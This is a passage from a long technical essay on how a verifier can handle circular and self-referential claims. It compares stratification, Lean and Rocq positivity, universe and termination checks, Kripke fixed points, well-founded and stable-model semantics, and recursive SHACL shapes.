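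If every claim comes with a level, the filter only has to compare two numbers for each arrow. Levels also exclude Yablo's infinite list, which has no cycle. Each sentence in the list would need a higher level than the next, so the levels would have to decrease forever, which is impossible for whole numbers that can't be negative. If a finite batch comes without levels, suitable ones can be assigned exactly when the graph has no cycle, by setting each claim's level to the length of the longest path of arrows leading out of it. On finite batches, Tarski's hierarchy therefore admits the same claims as a ban on cycles.

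People don't put subscripts on the word "true", and Kripke pointed out that they often couldn't choose the right one. John Dean's remark that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false must have a higher level than all of Nixon's remarks about Watergate. If Nixon makes the same remark about Dean, it must have a higher level than all of Dean's. No assignment of levels satisfies both, although the men's other statements usually settle whether the two remarks are true. The speakers can pass the filter only by narrowing what they say, for example to "Everything Nixon says about Watergate, apart from his remarks about me, is false."

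### Stratification

A ban on cycles also excludes definitions that database programmers use every day. *Evaluating Datalog via Tree Automata and Cycluits* gives a small program in Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from stored ones. *Evaluating Datalog via Tree Automata and Cycluits* (2018) states it in symbols, but it could describe a road map:

- Place x is connected to place y if a road leads from x to y.
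- Place x is connected to place y if a road leads from x to some place z, and z is connected to y.
- The map has a gap if some place x is not connected to some place y.

The second rule defines "connected" in terms of itself. This is harmless because a program can start with the roads and keep adding connections until it finds no more. It applies the third rule only after that, so "not" refers to a complete list.

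According to *On relating CTL to Datalog*, a set of rules is stratified if it can be arranged in layers so that whenever a rule for G mentions B, G's layer is at least as high as B's, and strictly higher if the rule denies B. Apt, Blair and Walker wrote one of the original papers on stratified programs in 1988. They were dissatisfied with the programming language Prolog, in which "not P" means that the program failed to prove P, so only people who knew how its interpreter worked could write programs with negation.

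The filter doesn't have to try out different layers. ExDatalog, a Datalog library, carries out the test in four steps, which look like this when applied to claims:

```
check(batch):
    1. draw an arrow from each claim to every claim whose truth it mentions
       mark the arrow + if the claim affirms the other, - if it denies it
    2. put two claims in the same group if arrows lead from each to the other
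    3. refuse every group that has a - arrow between two of its own members
    4. number the layers of the remaining claims from the bottom up
```

"B is true" produces a positive arrow and "B is false" a negative one. The condition of an "if" counts as a denial, because "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q". Two denials cancel out, so "It is false that B is false" gets a positive arrow. A claim such as "B and C are either both true or both false" depends on B both positively and negatively, and the cautious choice is to mark its arrows negative. The filter must also refuse any claim with an arrow into a refused group, because the verifier will have no value for the claims in that group.

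An arrow from a claim to itself counts as an arrow between members of a group, even if the group has only one member. The specimens then give the following results:

| Claims | Arrows within the group | Decision | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | Negative, to itself | Refuse | None |
| Truth-teller | Positive, to itself | Admit | Two |
| Curry claim | Negative, to itself | Refuse | None |
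| "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 1" | Negative, to itself | Refuse | One |
| Three-claim cycle | A to B positive, B to C negative, C to A negative, C to B positive | Refuse | One |

The filter rejects the three-claim cycle because A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, which puts all three in one group, and B denies C. It does this even though making A and B true and C false satisfies all three claims. It also rejects the cycle with either rewording of C from the first section, one of which gave two solutions and the other none, because B still denies C.

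The truth-teller passes the filter although it could consistently be either true or false. Datalog resolves this with the convention that nothing is true unless the rules derive it. The verifier works through the layers from the bottom. In each layer, it starts with every claim false and makes claims true as their content requires until nothing changes. This process must stop because claims within a layer only affirm one another, so making one true never removes the support for another. The truth-teller never receives any support, so it stays false. The compiler for Scallop, another language in the Datalog family, rejects the liar-like rule `is_true() = not is_true()`, for which no such process would settle.

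There may be several ways to layer a program, but they all give the same result, as *Evaluating Datalog via Tree Automata and Cycluits* points out. Verifiers that share Datalog's convention therefore avoid the disagreements described in the first section. *Extended Magic for Negation* (2019) describes the layered reading as universally accepted for stratified programs, and notes that no reading has that status for unstratified programs.

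The test is also fast. According to *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, a method that Tarjan published in 1972 finds the groups in linear time, so doubling the graph roughly doubles the work. Computing the values of a stratified set of rules also takes linear time. For rules that fail the test, one leading alternative is the well-founded semantics. *Extended Magic for Negation* gives its worst case as quadratic time, so doubling the size of the rules (with their variables filled in) can quadruple the work.

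A still more permissive filter counts the denials around each cycle and rejects only cycles with an odd number. It rejects the liar, which has one denial, but accepts the pair P, "Q is false", and Q, "P is false", which has two. A finite batch without odd cycles always has a consistent assignment, because the claims in each group can be split into two sets so that claims affirm members of their own set and deny members of the other. Rewriting the claims in one set as their opposites makes every arrow positive, and the layer-by-layer method then finds a solution. (An arrow of mixed dependence must count as both positive and negative here.) This filter prevents contradictions but not arbitrary verdicts, since P and Q have two solutions and Datalog's convention does not determine which to use. It still rejects the three-claim cycle, because the loop between B and C contains only one denial.

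### Rules that generate many claims

A filter often has to check a general rule before anyone has written out the claims that the rule produces. It can then draw a graph with one point for each property the rules define, instead of one for each claim. Yablo's list, in which each claim denies all later ones, comes from a one-line rule and has no cycle among its individual claims. But the rule makes the truth of each claim depend on other claims not being true, so in the graph of properties the point for truth has a negative arrow to itself, and the filter rejects the rule.

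Using the same coarse graph, the filter also rejects a standard rule about games: "A position is winning if some move from it leads to a position that is not winning." Suppose two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and a player who can't move loses. A position with no matches left is not winning. Positions with one or two matches are winning, because the player can take them all, and a position with three is not. The rule gives every position in this game a single value, but the filter rejects it because "winning" depends on "not winning". *Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)* (2013) notes that stratified Datalog expresses strictly fewer queries than Datalog with the well-founded reading of negation.

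The problem is worse for RDF, the web's standard format for facts, which stores every fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Küchenmeister, Ivliev and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Negation in RDF Rules*, found that the existing tests often fail there, because a single triple carries too little information to rule out dependencies. They examine which rules can affect which other rules, and then follow chains of such effects. In an introductory example from *Stratified Negation in RDF Rules*, a set of four rules fails the usual test and also the finer one. After the addition of three constraints on the data, a version of the finer test that takes constraints into account admits the set. (ShEx, a language for validating RDF data, also relies on stratification.)

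A filter that checks rules in advance also needs to have all of them. Madsen and Lhoták developed a language in which programs build and combine Datalog rules while they run. They say the test is straightforward for an ordinary Datalog program but less simple for programs in their language, because the rules don't exist until the program creates them.

### Strict positivity

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) don't let users apply "true" to every sentence, but they do let users define a type in terms of itself. In these programs, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a value of that type. A false proposition is a type without values. A function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q is a proof of "if P, then Q", and "not P" means "if P, then falsehood".

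Rocq's manual gives a definition that the program refuses:

```
Inductive I : Prop := not_I_I (not_I : I -> False) : I.
```

The line declares a proposition I that can be proved only by supplying a refutation of I. This is the liar paradox again, and because a refutation is a kind of "if … then", it is also a Curry claim. With the check switched off, a user can prove falsehood as follows.

1. Suppose there is a proof of I. Somebody must have made it from a refutation of I. Take out that refutation and apply it to the proof, which gives falsehood.
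2. Step 1 turns any proof of I into falsehood, so it is itself a refutation of I. By the definition, it yields a proof of I.
3. Apply the refutation from step 1 to the proof from step 2. The result is falsehood, and no assumption remains.

Taking the refutation out of a proof corresponds to release in the Curry derivation, and making a proof from a refutation corresponds to capture. Both proof assistants block the argument by requiring strict positivity. Roughly, the new type may not appear in the input types of any function that its values contain, however deeply the functions are nested.

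A type can allow a proof of falsehood even if its definition never mentions "False". Lean's *Inductive Types* gives the example of Bad, a type whose values consist of functions from Bad to Bad, and explains that it would allow a circular proof of falsehood. Rocq's manual works through the same type under the name Lam, where each value l contains a function x. A user could define a recursive function that, given l, calls itself on x(l), and declare that it returns a proof of falsehood. Rocq's termination check would accept this function because it treats x(l) as smaller than l, since x came out of l. But if x returns its input unchanged, x(l) is l, and the recursion never ends. Rocq would still accept the endless call as a proof of falsehood, so its termination check is safe only because the positivity check has already excluded types like Lam.

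Rocq also refuses definitions in which the type is an input to an input, although the two reversals cancel out as two denials do. Counting denials was enough for finite batches of true-or-false claims, but it isn't enough here. The manual's example is:

```
Inductive A : Type := introA : ((A -> Prop) -> Prop) -> A.
```

A function from A to propositions defines the set of values of A for which the proposition holds. The definition would let a user give every such set its own label in A. The set of all labels that don't belong to the set they label would then have a label too, and that label would belong to the set exactly when it didn't, which is Russell's paradox. The manual credits this argument to Thierry Coquand and Christine Paulin.

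The positivity check costs little, since the program examines each definition once, when the user enters it, and never has to look at the type's values. Lean's manual openly describes the rule as conservative, and users run into harmless definitions that it excludes. Konstantoulas (2023), in *kernel error in inductive definition*, reported this one:

```
inductive IndStr where
  | composite : (n : Nat) → (if n = 0 then IndStr else IndStr) → IndStr
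```

Both branches of the "if" are the same type, so the condition makes no difference. Lean rejected the definition because its check doesn't look inside the branches. Another user, Arthur Adjedj, noted that Coq's check does, and suggested getting round the problem in Lean by writing separate cases for zero and for the other numbers.

Other refusals reflect missing knowledge. Coq refuses a type t whose definition nests t inside itself, in the part `t (t A) -> t A`. A comment beside this test case in *positivity.v* gives the reason as "no proof of soundness yet". Lean similarly refuses a general definition called Fix, which takes any type-building operation f and makes a type whose values contain f applied to the type itself. Fix would be harmless if f meant "lists of", but it would produce Bad if f meant "functions from a type to itself". Lean can't determine which f a user will choose,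 much as Rego's compiler can't determine what a request will contain.

### Universe levels and Girard's paradox

Types are themselves values in Lean and Rocq. For example, the type of natural numbers belongs to a type called Type in Lean and Set in Rocq. In 1971 the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a system in which Type also belongs to Type, which would be convenient, but Jean-Yves Girard showed in 1972 that a system of this kind is inconsistent.

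Girard's paradox adapts an older one about well-orderings, which are orderings with no endless descending sequence. The collection of all well-orderings, arranged by length, is itself a well-ordering, so it is one of its own members. But it is also longer than every member, so it would have to be longer than itself. If Type belongs to Type, a user can form this collection inside the type theory and carry out the argument as a formal proof of falsehood.

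Both proof assistants prevent this with a ladder of types, called universes, which is a modern descendant of Russell's levels. Each universe belongs to the next one up, and a new type that contains values from a universe must be placed high enough to hold them. Rocq's manual shows the check refusing this definition:

```
Inductive exSet (P : Set -> Prop) : Set :=
  exS_intro : forall X : Set, P X -> exSet P.
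```

Each value of exSet contains a type X from Set and a proof that X has the property P. Rocq rejects the definition with the error "Cannot enforce Set+1 <= Set" because exSet is itself declared in Set, and Set is one level too high to fit inside one of its own members. Rocq accepts the same definition if the user declares exSet in Type, where Rocq can assign it a higher level.

Users rarely write the levels themselves. Rocq collects conditions of the form "this level is at most that one" and "this level is strictly below that one", and checks whether any numbers satisfy them all. Stratification defines its layers with the same two conditions, and no numbers can satisfy them if they form a cycle that includes a "strictly below". According to an older edition of Rocq's manual, the program keeps one graph of these conditions for everything the user has loaded. The check therefore needs more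 memory than the positivity check, and its result depends on what else is loaded. Two libraries can each pass alone and fail together, as the two sides of the card did in the previous section.

Rocq's refusal of exSet depends partly on settings. Rocq accepts the same definition for propositions, and the manual's rules also allow it for Set if the user starts Rocq with the `-impredicative-set` option, with limits on how users may take such values apart. Other refusals look excessive but are justified. In *Why does Lean enforce strict positivity in inductive defs?*, nrs (2024) asked why Lean rejected a type translated from Agda, another proof assistant. Mario Carneiro, who works on Lean's theory, replied that the type was already strictly positive and only needed to move up one universe, and he proved in Lean that leaving it at the lower level would be contradictory.

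### Termination checks

Stratification admits the truth-teller, but a proof assistant has to exclude a proof that similarly relies on itself. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* describes the danger as arguing that P is true because P is true. A recursive function that never returns could encode this argument, because any code that calls it treats its declared result as a proof.

Lean's developers illustrate this with a function that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a given test produces a value, then returns that value. It would return 11 if the test were for the square root of 121, but it would search forever if the test never produced a value. Because that search never returns a result, a user could declare its result to be of any type, including a proof that 1 = 0. Lean would then have a theorem that 1 = 0.

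No program can decide exactly which programs halt, so Lean and Rocq accept a recursive function only if they can find evidence that it halts. The simplest evidence is structural, meaning that each recursive call works on a part of the original input, such as the rest of a list or the number before n. Since every input has finitely many parts, the calls must end. Lean's manual gives an example of a function that always halts but fails the check.

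The function lists the numbers below n. If n is 0, it returns an empty list. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from n, puts the result on the list and calls itself on that result. The structural rule doesn't recognise n − 1 as a part of n, because the function gets it by subtraction instead of by taking n apart. Lean then tries to prove that n − 1 is smaller than n. It fails because the proof needs the fact that n is not zero, which the function tests with `==`. If the user writes `=` instead, Lean finds the proof and accepts the function. Rocq's manual has a similar example, an addition function declared to shrink its first input when it actually shrinks its second. The function halts, but Rocq rejects it until the user corrects the declaration.

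The structural check is quick. When it fails, Lean searches for another quantity that decreases with every call, and users can save time by naming the quantity themselves. Functions that pass this second way are often slow to compute inside the proof checker, because the checker has to work through the proof that they halt.

### Exemptions

Users who are sure that a refused definition is harmless can often override these checks. *Controlling typing flags with commands (no attribute)* (SimonBoulier, 2019) added commands that let Coq's users switch the termination, positivity and universe checks off and on. According to Rocq's manual, switching them off can make the system inconsistent. In the manual's example, Rocq accepts two functions once the termination check is off. One is declared to take a number and return a proof of falsehood, but it calls itself on the same number forever. The other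 is the Ackermann function, which takes a pair of numbers and always halts. Rocq normally refuses this version of it because no single input shrinks in every call, although it accepts a version written as one recursive function inside another.

Exempting one definition at a time is safer, and Rocq provides the `bypass_check` marker for this. The `Print Assumptions` command lists the exemptions a theorem depends on. For the Ackermann function, it reports "ackermann is assumed to be guarded", but readers see this only if they run the command.

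Lean lets users exempt definitions from some checks, but it restricts what proofs can do with them. If a user marks a function `partial`, Lean skips the termination check but treats the function as opaque, so proofs can establish very little about it. Lean also requires the function's result type to have at least one value, so nobody can use a partial function to prove a falsehood. The marker `unsafe` removes these restrictions and the positivity check on types, but every definition that refers to an unsafe one must also be marked `unsafe`, so ordinary theorems can't rely on unsafe definitions.

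Some users find this too strict. Adjedj (2023), in *unsafe customizations*, asked for a switch like Coq's and gave the example of a type whose values contain lookup tables of further values of the same type, which Lean refuses although Adjedj considered it sound. Experienced users could then take responsibility for such definitions, as they already do when they add an axiom. Carneiro objected that people use a proof assistant for its soundness, and that independent programs for rechecking Lean's proofs have no such switch. (Lean's built-in checker can also fail without an exemption, as a bug in 2026 showed.)

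When an operator of a verifier for ordinary claims admits a refused claim by hand, the exemption should cover only that claim, and the verifier should mark every verdict that depends on it. A list of exemptions like Rocq's may be enough if people read each verdict before acting on it. If the verifier automatically adds its verdicts to its premises, it needs a rule like Lean's that keeps anything derived from an exempted claim out of those premises.

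## Admitting circular claims and computing their values

Stratification excludes the three-claim cycle even though it has exactly one consistent assignment. A verifier can instead admit circular claims, compute whether each has a value, and label those that don't. This excludes fewer harmless claims but requires more computation, and the methods for doing it give different results for some claims. All these methods finish on a finite batch whose factual parts the verifier can check.

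### Starting from "unknown"

Kripke's construction does not loop like the recursive program in the first section, because it starts by marking every claim "unknown". It then needs rules for compound claims with unknown parts, which Kripke took from the logician Stephen Kleene. Under these strong Kleene rules, a compound gets a value as soon as its known parts determine it.

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
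|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

When both parts have values, the ordinary rules apply, and "If P, then Q" again means "not P, or Q". "Snow is white, or the liar is true" is true because snow is white, whether or not the liar sentence has a value. Kripke stressed that "unknown" means the absence of a truth value, not a third truth value.

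The procedure is short:

```
settle(batch):
    mark every claim "unknown"
    repeat:
        work out every claim from the current marks
        if no mark would change: stop
        replace the old marks with the new ones
```

The rules give a compound a value only if its unknown parts cannot affect that value, so a claim that has become true or false never changes again. Every round except the last therefore gives at least one more claim a value, and *n* claims need at most *n* + 1 rounds. The final marks are a fixed point, because re-evaluating the claims doesn't change the marks. Kripke proved that it is the least fixed point, meaning that the claims with values in it, called the grounded claims, have the same values in every other fixed point.

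On the three-claim cycle the procedure stops in the first round with nothing settled, because every claim is waiting for another. The same happens, as Bae notes, in every circular system that contains no constants. But suppose that A reads "2 + 2 = 4" instead of "B is true":

| Round | A: "2 + 2 = 4" | B: "C is false" | C: "A is false and B is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | unknown | unknown | unknown |
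| 1 | true | unknown | unknown |
| 2 | true | unknown | false |
| 3 | true | true | false |

In round 2, C becomes false while B is still unknown, because "A is false" is false and one false part is enough to make an "and" statement false. Stratification and a ban on cycles would both still reject B and C, because the two claims mention each other. If A read "2 + 2 = 5", C would be true exactly when B was, and B and C would form the same paradox as the two sides of the card in the second section. The procedure would then leave both unknown. It can tell the two cases apart because it uses whether A is true, which a filter that checks only form ignores.

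The procedure also assigns a value to "If this sentence is true, then 1 = 1", another claim that stratification rejects. The claim comes out true in the first round because its second half, "1 = 1", is true.

The round in which a claim gets its value serves as its level, as in Tarski's hierarchy, but the speaker doesn't have to choose it. In Kripke's example, a claim about sentences at levels 2, 4 and 13 ends up at level 14.

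### Other fixed points

The liar, the truth-teller and the three-claim cycle all stay unknown, so that mark alone doesn't show that a claim is paradoxical. Kripke distinguished such claims by looking at the other fixed points. If the procedure starts with the truth-teller marked true or false, the truth-teller keeps that value. The liar is unknown in every fixed point, which makes it paradoxical by Kripke's definition. The three-claim cycle has two fixed points. In one, all three claims are unknown, and in the other, A and B are true and C is false.

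Kripke called a fixed point intrinsic if none of its values conflicts with a value in any other fixed point, and showed that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point. It gives the three-claim cycle its only solution and leaves the liar and the truth-teller without values. This suits a verifier because it assigns as many values as possible without making an arbitrary choice, and a liar in the batch can stay unknown. The drawback is that the obvious program tries three marks for every claim, which means 59,049 combinations for ten claims, compared with 1,024 when each claim must be true or false.

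### Exhaustive search and solvers

A constraint solver can find the four labels from the first section without listing every assignment. For each claim, it searches for a consistent assignment in which the claim is true, then for one in which it is false. For A in the three-claim cycle, only the first search succeeds, so A is true. Both searches fail for the liar, and both succeed for the truth-teller. Each search can take exponential time in the worst case. Bae suggests restating rules that refer to one another as constraints and giving them to a solver, not to a language model alone.

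Search can fail to find a value for a claim that Kripke's procedure counts as true. A batch containing the liar and "Snow is white, or the liar is true" has no consistent assignment, so search labels both claims "no consistent value", even though the second is true because snow is white. Separating unconnected claims doesn't help, because the second claim mentions the first. A better design runs Kripke's procedure first, keeps the values it finds, and searches only among the claims still unknown, which also makes the search smaller.

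### Well-founded semantics

Programmers who work with logic programs have a different way of handling circular rules. A logic program consists of rules like Datalog's, and "not C" means, as in Prolog, that C cannot be derived. The three-claim cycle becomes:

```
A if B
B if not C
C if not A and B
```

Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf set out one reading of such programs in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs* (1991). It too starts with nothing known, but it has an extra way of making claims false. Each round has two steps, as Okulmus and Šimkus explain in *SHACL Validation under the Well-founded Semantics*:

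1. Make a claim true if all the conditions of one of its rules hold.
2. Find the largest set of claims that have no support from outside the set. Every rule for a claim in this set either has a condition that has already failed or requires another claim in the set, or the same claim, to be true. Make all these claims false.

The truth-teller, "T if T", requires only that T itself be true, so step 2 makes it false. The liar, "L if not L", doesn't require any claim to be true, so step 2 doesn't apply to it. Its condition never holds either, so it stays undefined. The three-claim cycle also stays undefined, because B requires only that C not be true, so step 2 can't make B false, and A and C both rely on B.

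An example from Okulmus and Šimkus shows what the extra step adds. Written as claims, their five rules are:

- F: "G and H are true."
- G: "F and I are true."
- H: "G is false."
- I: "J is true."
- J: "I is false."

F and G support only each other, so both become false in the first round, and H becomes true in the second. I and J repeat the card paradox and stay undefined. Kripke's procedure would leave all five unknown, and a search would find no consistent assignment for the batch.

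Lonc and Truszczyński, in *On the problem of computing the well-founded semantics*, give a more exact version of the quadratic time limit from the previous section. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of claims multiplied by the size of the program, measured by how many times claims appear in its rules. A batch of 1,000 claims with 5,000 appearances would therefore take at most some constant multiple of five million steps. They also found a faster algorithm for programs in which each rule affirms at most one claim, and it runs in linear time on many of these programs.

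The verdict "false" on the truth-teller follows Datalog's convention. This convention suits a database, where a record that nothing supports should count as absent. For a truth-teller in ordinary language, "false" is no more accurate than "true", so a verifier that follows the convention should tell its users that it does.

### Stable models

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, proposed a method that begins with a guess and tests it:

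1. Guess which claims are true.
2. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the guess satisfies them.
4. Starting with no true claims, apply the remaining rules until they add nothing new. If the result is the original guess, the guess is a stable model.

For the three-claim cycle, one guess is that A and B are true and C is false. The rule for C requires "not A", which contradicts the guess, so the method deletes that rule. The rule for B requires "not C", which holds under the guess, so the method removes that condition and leaves B with none. The remaining rules give B and then A, which matches the guess. No other guess passes, so the method finds the cycle's solution.

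Guessing that the truth-teller is true fails, because the rule "T if T" can't derive T without already having T. Guessing that it is false passes. Both guesses fail for the liar. Guessing that it is true deletes the only rule that could make it true, and guessing that it is false removes that rule's condition, which makes it true. When P is the claim "Q is false" and Q is the claim "P is false", the pair has two stable models. Gelfond and Lifschitz saw hardly any reasonable way to choose between them, and they applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one stable model.

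Stable models take longer to compute than the well-founded semantics. Deciding whether an ordinary logic program has a stable model is NP-complete, a result that *Trichotomy and Dichotomy Results on the Complexity of Reasoning* (2010) credits to Marek and Truszczyński. Trying every combination of true and false for *n* claims takes time proportional to 2ⁿ times the size of the program. For programs in which no rule has more than one condition, *Computing stable models*, by Lonc and Truszczyński, reduces 2ⁿ to about 1.442ⁿ. With 40 claims, that lowers this factor from about a trillion to about 2.3 million, but it still grows exponentially.

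A verifier can often avoid this slower method. Gelfond and Lifschitz cite a theorem that if the well-founded semantics gives every claim a value, those values are the program's only stable model. The verifier therefore needs the slower method only when some claims remain undefined.

Kripke's example "Either this sentence or its negation is true" separates the methods further:

| Method | Three-claim cycle | Liar | Truth-teller | Kripke's either-or sentence | Worst-case time |
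|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's least fixed point | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Claims × size of batch |
| Search or solver | A, B true; C false | No solution | Two solutions | True | Exponential |
| Well-founded semantics | Undefined | Undefined | False | Undefined | Claims × size of batch |
| Stable models | A, B true; C false | No stable model | False | No stable model | Exponential |

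Search assigns "true" to the either-or sentence because the sentence holds whichever value one assumes. The sentence has no stable model because, once one guesses that it is true, the only rule left is "X if X", which can't establish X without already assuming it. Someone who reads "no stable model" as "paradox" would therefore reject a sentence with exactly one consistent value. For claims in ordinary language, running Kripke's procedure and then search is safer than using stable models, because it doesn't count a claim as false merely for lack of support.

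### Time and step limits

The crude alternative to all these methods is to run the verifier for a fixed time and reject any claim it hasn't finished checking. This rejects the liar and the solvable cycle, but also long calculations and ordinary claims that arrived when the server was busy, because a timeout shows only that one program on one machine didn't finish in time.

Okulmus and Šimkus compared four programs that check web data against recursive rules, with a limit of 15 minutes per test. On one set of 20 tests, their own program ShaWell timed out on one, SHaclEX on seven and Apache Jena on all 20. The fourth program, Shacl-Sparql, couldn't read the tests. On another set of three tests, Shacl-Sparql took a quarter of a second on average and ShaWell about three minutes. A one-second limit would have made those three tests look impossible with ShaWell but easy with Shacl-Sparql.

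Limiting a verifier by steps instead of seconds makes the result repeatable, but reaching the limit still isn't evidence of paradox. If Kripke's procedure completes a round without changing a mark, however, the remaining claims are certainly ungrounded, and more time would not help. A log should record whether the procedure stopped because it reached the limit or because nothing changed.

Some systems record a failed check as an undefined value. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoner that asks a language model whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. If the call times out or the answer is not in the required form, the reasoner records "undefined" for that question. It takes a majority vote over repeated calls and stores the result permanently, so that a statement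 keeps the same value throughout a proof. A network fault that lasted through most of the calls would therefore leave an ordinary statement permanently undefined. A verifier should return "declined" after a timeout and allow a later attempt.

### The revenge problem

Suppose a verifier uses Kripke's procedure and reports that "This sentence is not true" is neither true nor false. As in the first section, a user can reply that this report seems to make the sentence true. Philosophers call this the revenge problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can build a new paradox from any status a solution gives the liar sentence, if sentences may mention that status freely.

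Under the strong Kleene rules, "not" applied to "unknown" gives "unknown", so the program never accepts that the sentence is not true, which blocks the user's argument. This stops working once claims can mention the mark "unknown" itself. Let "X is unknown" be true if X currently has that mark and false otherwise, and let V be the claim "V is false or V is unknown".

| Round | V is false | V is unknown | New mark for V |
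|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | true |
| 4 | false | false | false |

The marks alternate forever. Kripke's procedure was certain to stop because it never withdrew a value, but "X is unknown" changes from true to false as soon as X gets a value, so its first value has to be withdrawn. Renaming the "unknown" label doesn't help, since a writer can use the new name in the claim.

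#### Keeping labels out of claims

Kripke kept such labels in a metalanguage, a separate language for talking about the claims. He found this acceptable because words such as "grounded" and "paradoxical", unlike "true", aren't used in their exact sense in ordinary speech until philosophers start to reflect on that speech. A verifier can do the same by writing its labels in a separate field of its report and refusing claims that mention them. A second verifier could then check claims about the finished report.

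This brings back Tarski's levels, as Kripke admitted, because the first verifier can't confirm the true statement "The liar has no truth value". A filter for ordinary language must also recognise every paraphrase of a label, which is as hard as recognising every paraphrase of "this sentence".

Kripke also described a way to recover part of the missing statement. After the procedure stops, the program treats "true" as false of every sentence it hasn't marked true. It can then accept "The liar is not true". But that is the liar sentence itself, so the program now accepts a sentence to which its own word "true" doesn't apply. The capture rule from the first section therefore fails, and expressing truth for the enlarged language requires another word for truth.

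#### Tolerating contradictions

Philosophers call a logic that rejects explosion paraconsistent. One of the simplest, LP, uses the strong Kleene tables, but its third mark means "both true and false". The liar gets this mark, and reasoners may rely on any statement that is true, even if it is also false.

LP blocks the last step of the first section's proof about the bridge. Suppose that the liar is both true and false and that "The bridge can carry forty tonnes" is only false. Then "The liar is true, or the bridge can carry forty tonnes" and "The liar is not true" are both at least true, but the conclusion, "The bridge can carry forty tonnes", is not. The step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q is therefore invalid in LP.

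Allen and colleagues tested a related logic on a medication-safety database with 228 statements entered directly and 712 inferred from them. Their reasoner found 92 contradictions, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, and none of them spread to the rest of the database. The contradictions came from medical errors rather than liar sentences, so the test does not show how the reasoner would treat a paradox. In other tests, on factual questions, asking separately whether a claim could be verified and whether it could be refuted raised the accuracy score by about six percentage points, but the system declined to answer more often.

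LP also blocks useful arguments. An engineer who knows that the fault is in the pump or the valve, and that it is not in the pump, concludes that it is in the valve. LP doesn't allow this without the assumption that "The fault is in the pump" isn't both true and false. Modus ponens fails in the same way when "if P, then Q" means "not P, or Q". A designer who adds a stronger "if" to restore modus ponens has to deal with the Curry claim again.

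#### Revising values in stages

Belnap and Gupta's revision theory of truth starts with a guess of true or false for every claim, then re-evaluates the claims repeatedly. The liar switches between true and false forever, and the theory describes it by that behaviour instead of giving it a fixed label. The truth-teller keeps whichever value it started with. In the full theory, re-evaluation continues past every finite stage, and a claim that has settled on a value before a limit stage keeps that value at the limit. For a finite batch of claims, the program can stop when an earlier assignment of values recurs.

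This explains the liar better than it explains solvable cycles. As the first section showed, re-evaluation finds the three-claim cycle's solution only if it starts from that solution. Bae examined 56 circular systems with exactly one consistent assignment and found that only 15 reached it from every starting guess. A verifier that treated switching as a sign of paradox could therefore reject the other 41.

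Revenge paradoxes can arise here too if claims may mention the process's outcome, as in "This sentence does not settle on true". If the sentence settles on true, what it asserts is false. If it doesn't, it is correct, but the process never confirms it as true. To exclude this sentence, the designer again has to keep the theory's own vocabulary out of the claims.

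## A worked case: recursive rules in web data validation

The methods in the previous section give different verdicts on the same circular claims, so the designers of a validation language have to choose between them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, released such a language in 2017 without making that choice. Some validators for the language now accept data that others reject, and the W3C's working group is still discussing what to do.

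### SHACL and ShEx

Facts in the RDF format, such as the triple "Alice, has manager, Bob", form a graph, with a node for each person or thing and an arrow for each relation. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) and ShEx (Shape Expressions) are the main languages for stating what an RDF graph must look like. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft of the next version of SHACL, gives the example of a "shape" for people, under which a person has at most one social security number and works only for things that the data lists as companies. The shape's targets, the nodes that must conform to it, are all nodes of the class Person. A validator checks every target and reports violations.

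Each check settles a claim of the form "this node conforms to this shape". A shape can refer to other shapes, so these claims can depend on one another. The dependency graph has a point for each node-shape pair. A shape is recursive if it refers to itself, directly or through other shapes. A recursive shape can create cycles among the claims, but whether it does usually depends on the data.

### Two people who manage each other

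*SHACL Profile proposal* (scotthenninger, 2026) gives an example of a shape that requires every person to have at least one manager and every manager to conform to the same shape. In the data, Alice and Bob are each other's managers. A validator that checks Alice by checking Bob, and Bob by checking Alice, never finishes.

Alice conforms exactly when Bob does, so it is consistent for both to conform or for neither to, as with a truth-teller split into two claims. The standard ways to choose between these assignments are to take the least or the greatest fixed point. To find the least fixed point, a validator starts with nobody conforming and adds people whose conditions hold until nothing changes. To find the greatest, it starts with everybody conforming and removes people whose conditions fail until nothing changes.

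| Step | Least fixed point | Greatest fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Neither conforms | Both conform |
| Check Alice | Bob doesn't conform, so she is not added | Bob conforms, so she stays |
| Check Bob | Alice doesn't conform, so he is not added | Alice conforms, so he stays |
| Verdict | Both fail | Both pass |

(Kripke's least fixed point, which starts from "unknown" instead, would leave both people without a verdict.)

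Neither method makes this shape useful. Under the least fixed point, everyone in every organization fails, because the first person to conform would need a manager who already conformed. Under the greatest fixed point, everyone in an ordinary hierarchy still fails. The chief executive fails for lack of a manager, then the people directly below fail, and so on down. Whoever writes such a shape probably wants an exception for the person at the top. With that exception, everyone in an ordinary hierarchy passes under both methods, and the methods disagree only about loops.

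The better verdict on a loop depends on the rule's purpose. Okulmus and Šimkus consider a shape that counts people as employees if the data lists them as such or if they have a superior who is an employee. The data doesn't list Drew as an employee but records Drew as Drew's own superior. The greatest fixed point includes Drew as an employee on the strength of this circular reasoning, while the least fixed point does not. The least fixed point also suits a shape for folders inside folders, because any folder that contains itself then fails validation.

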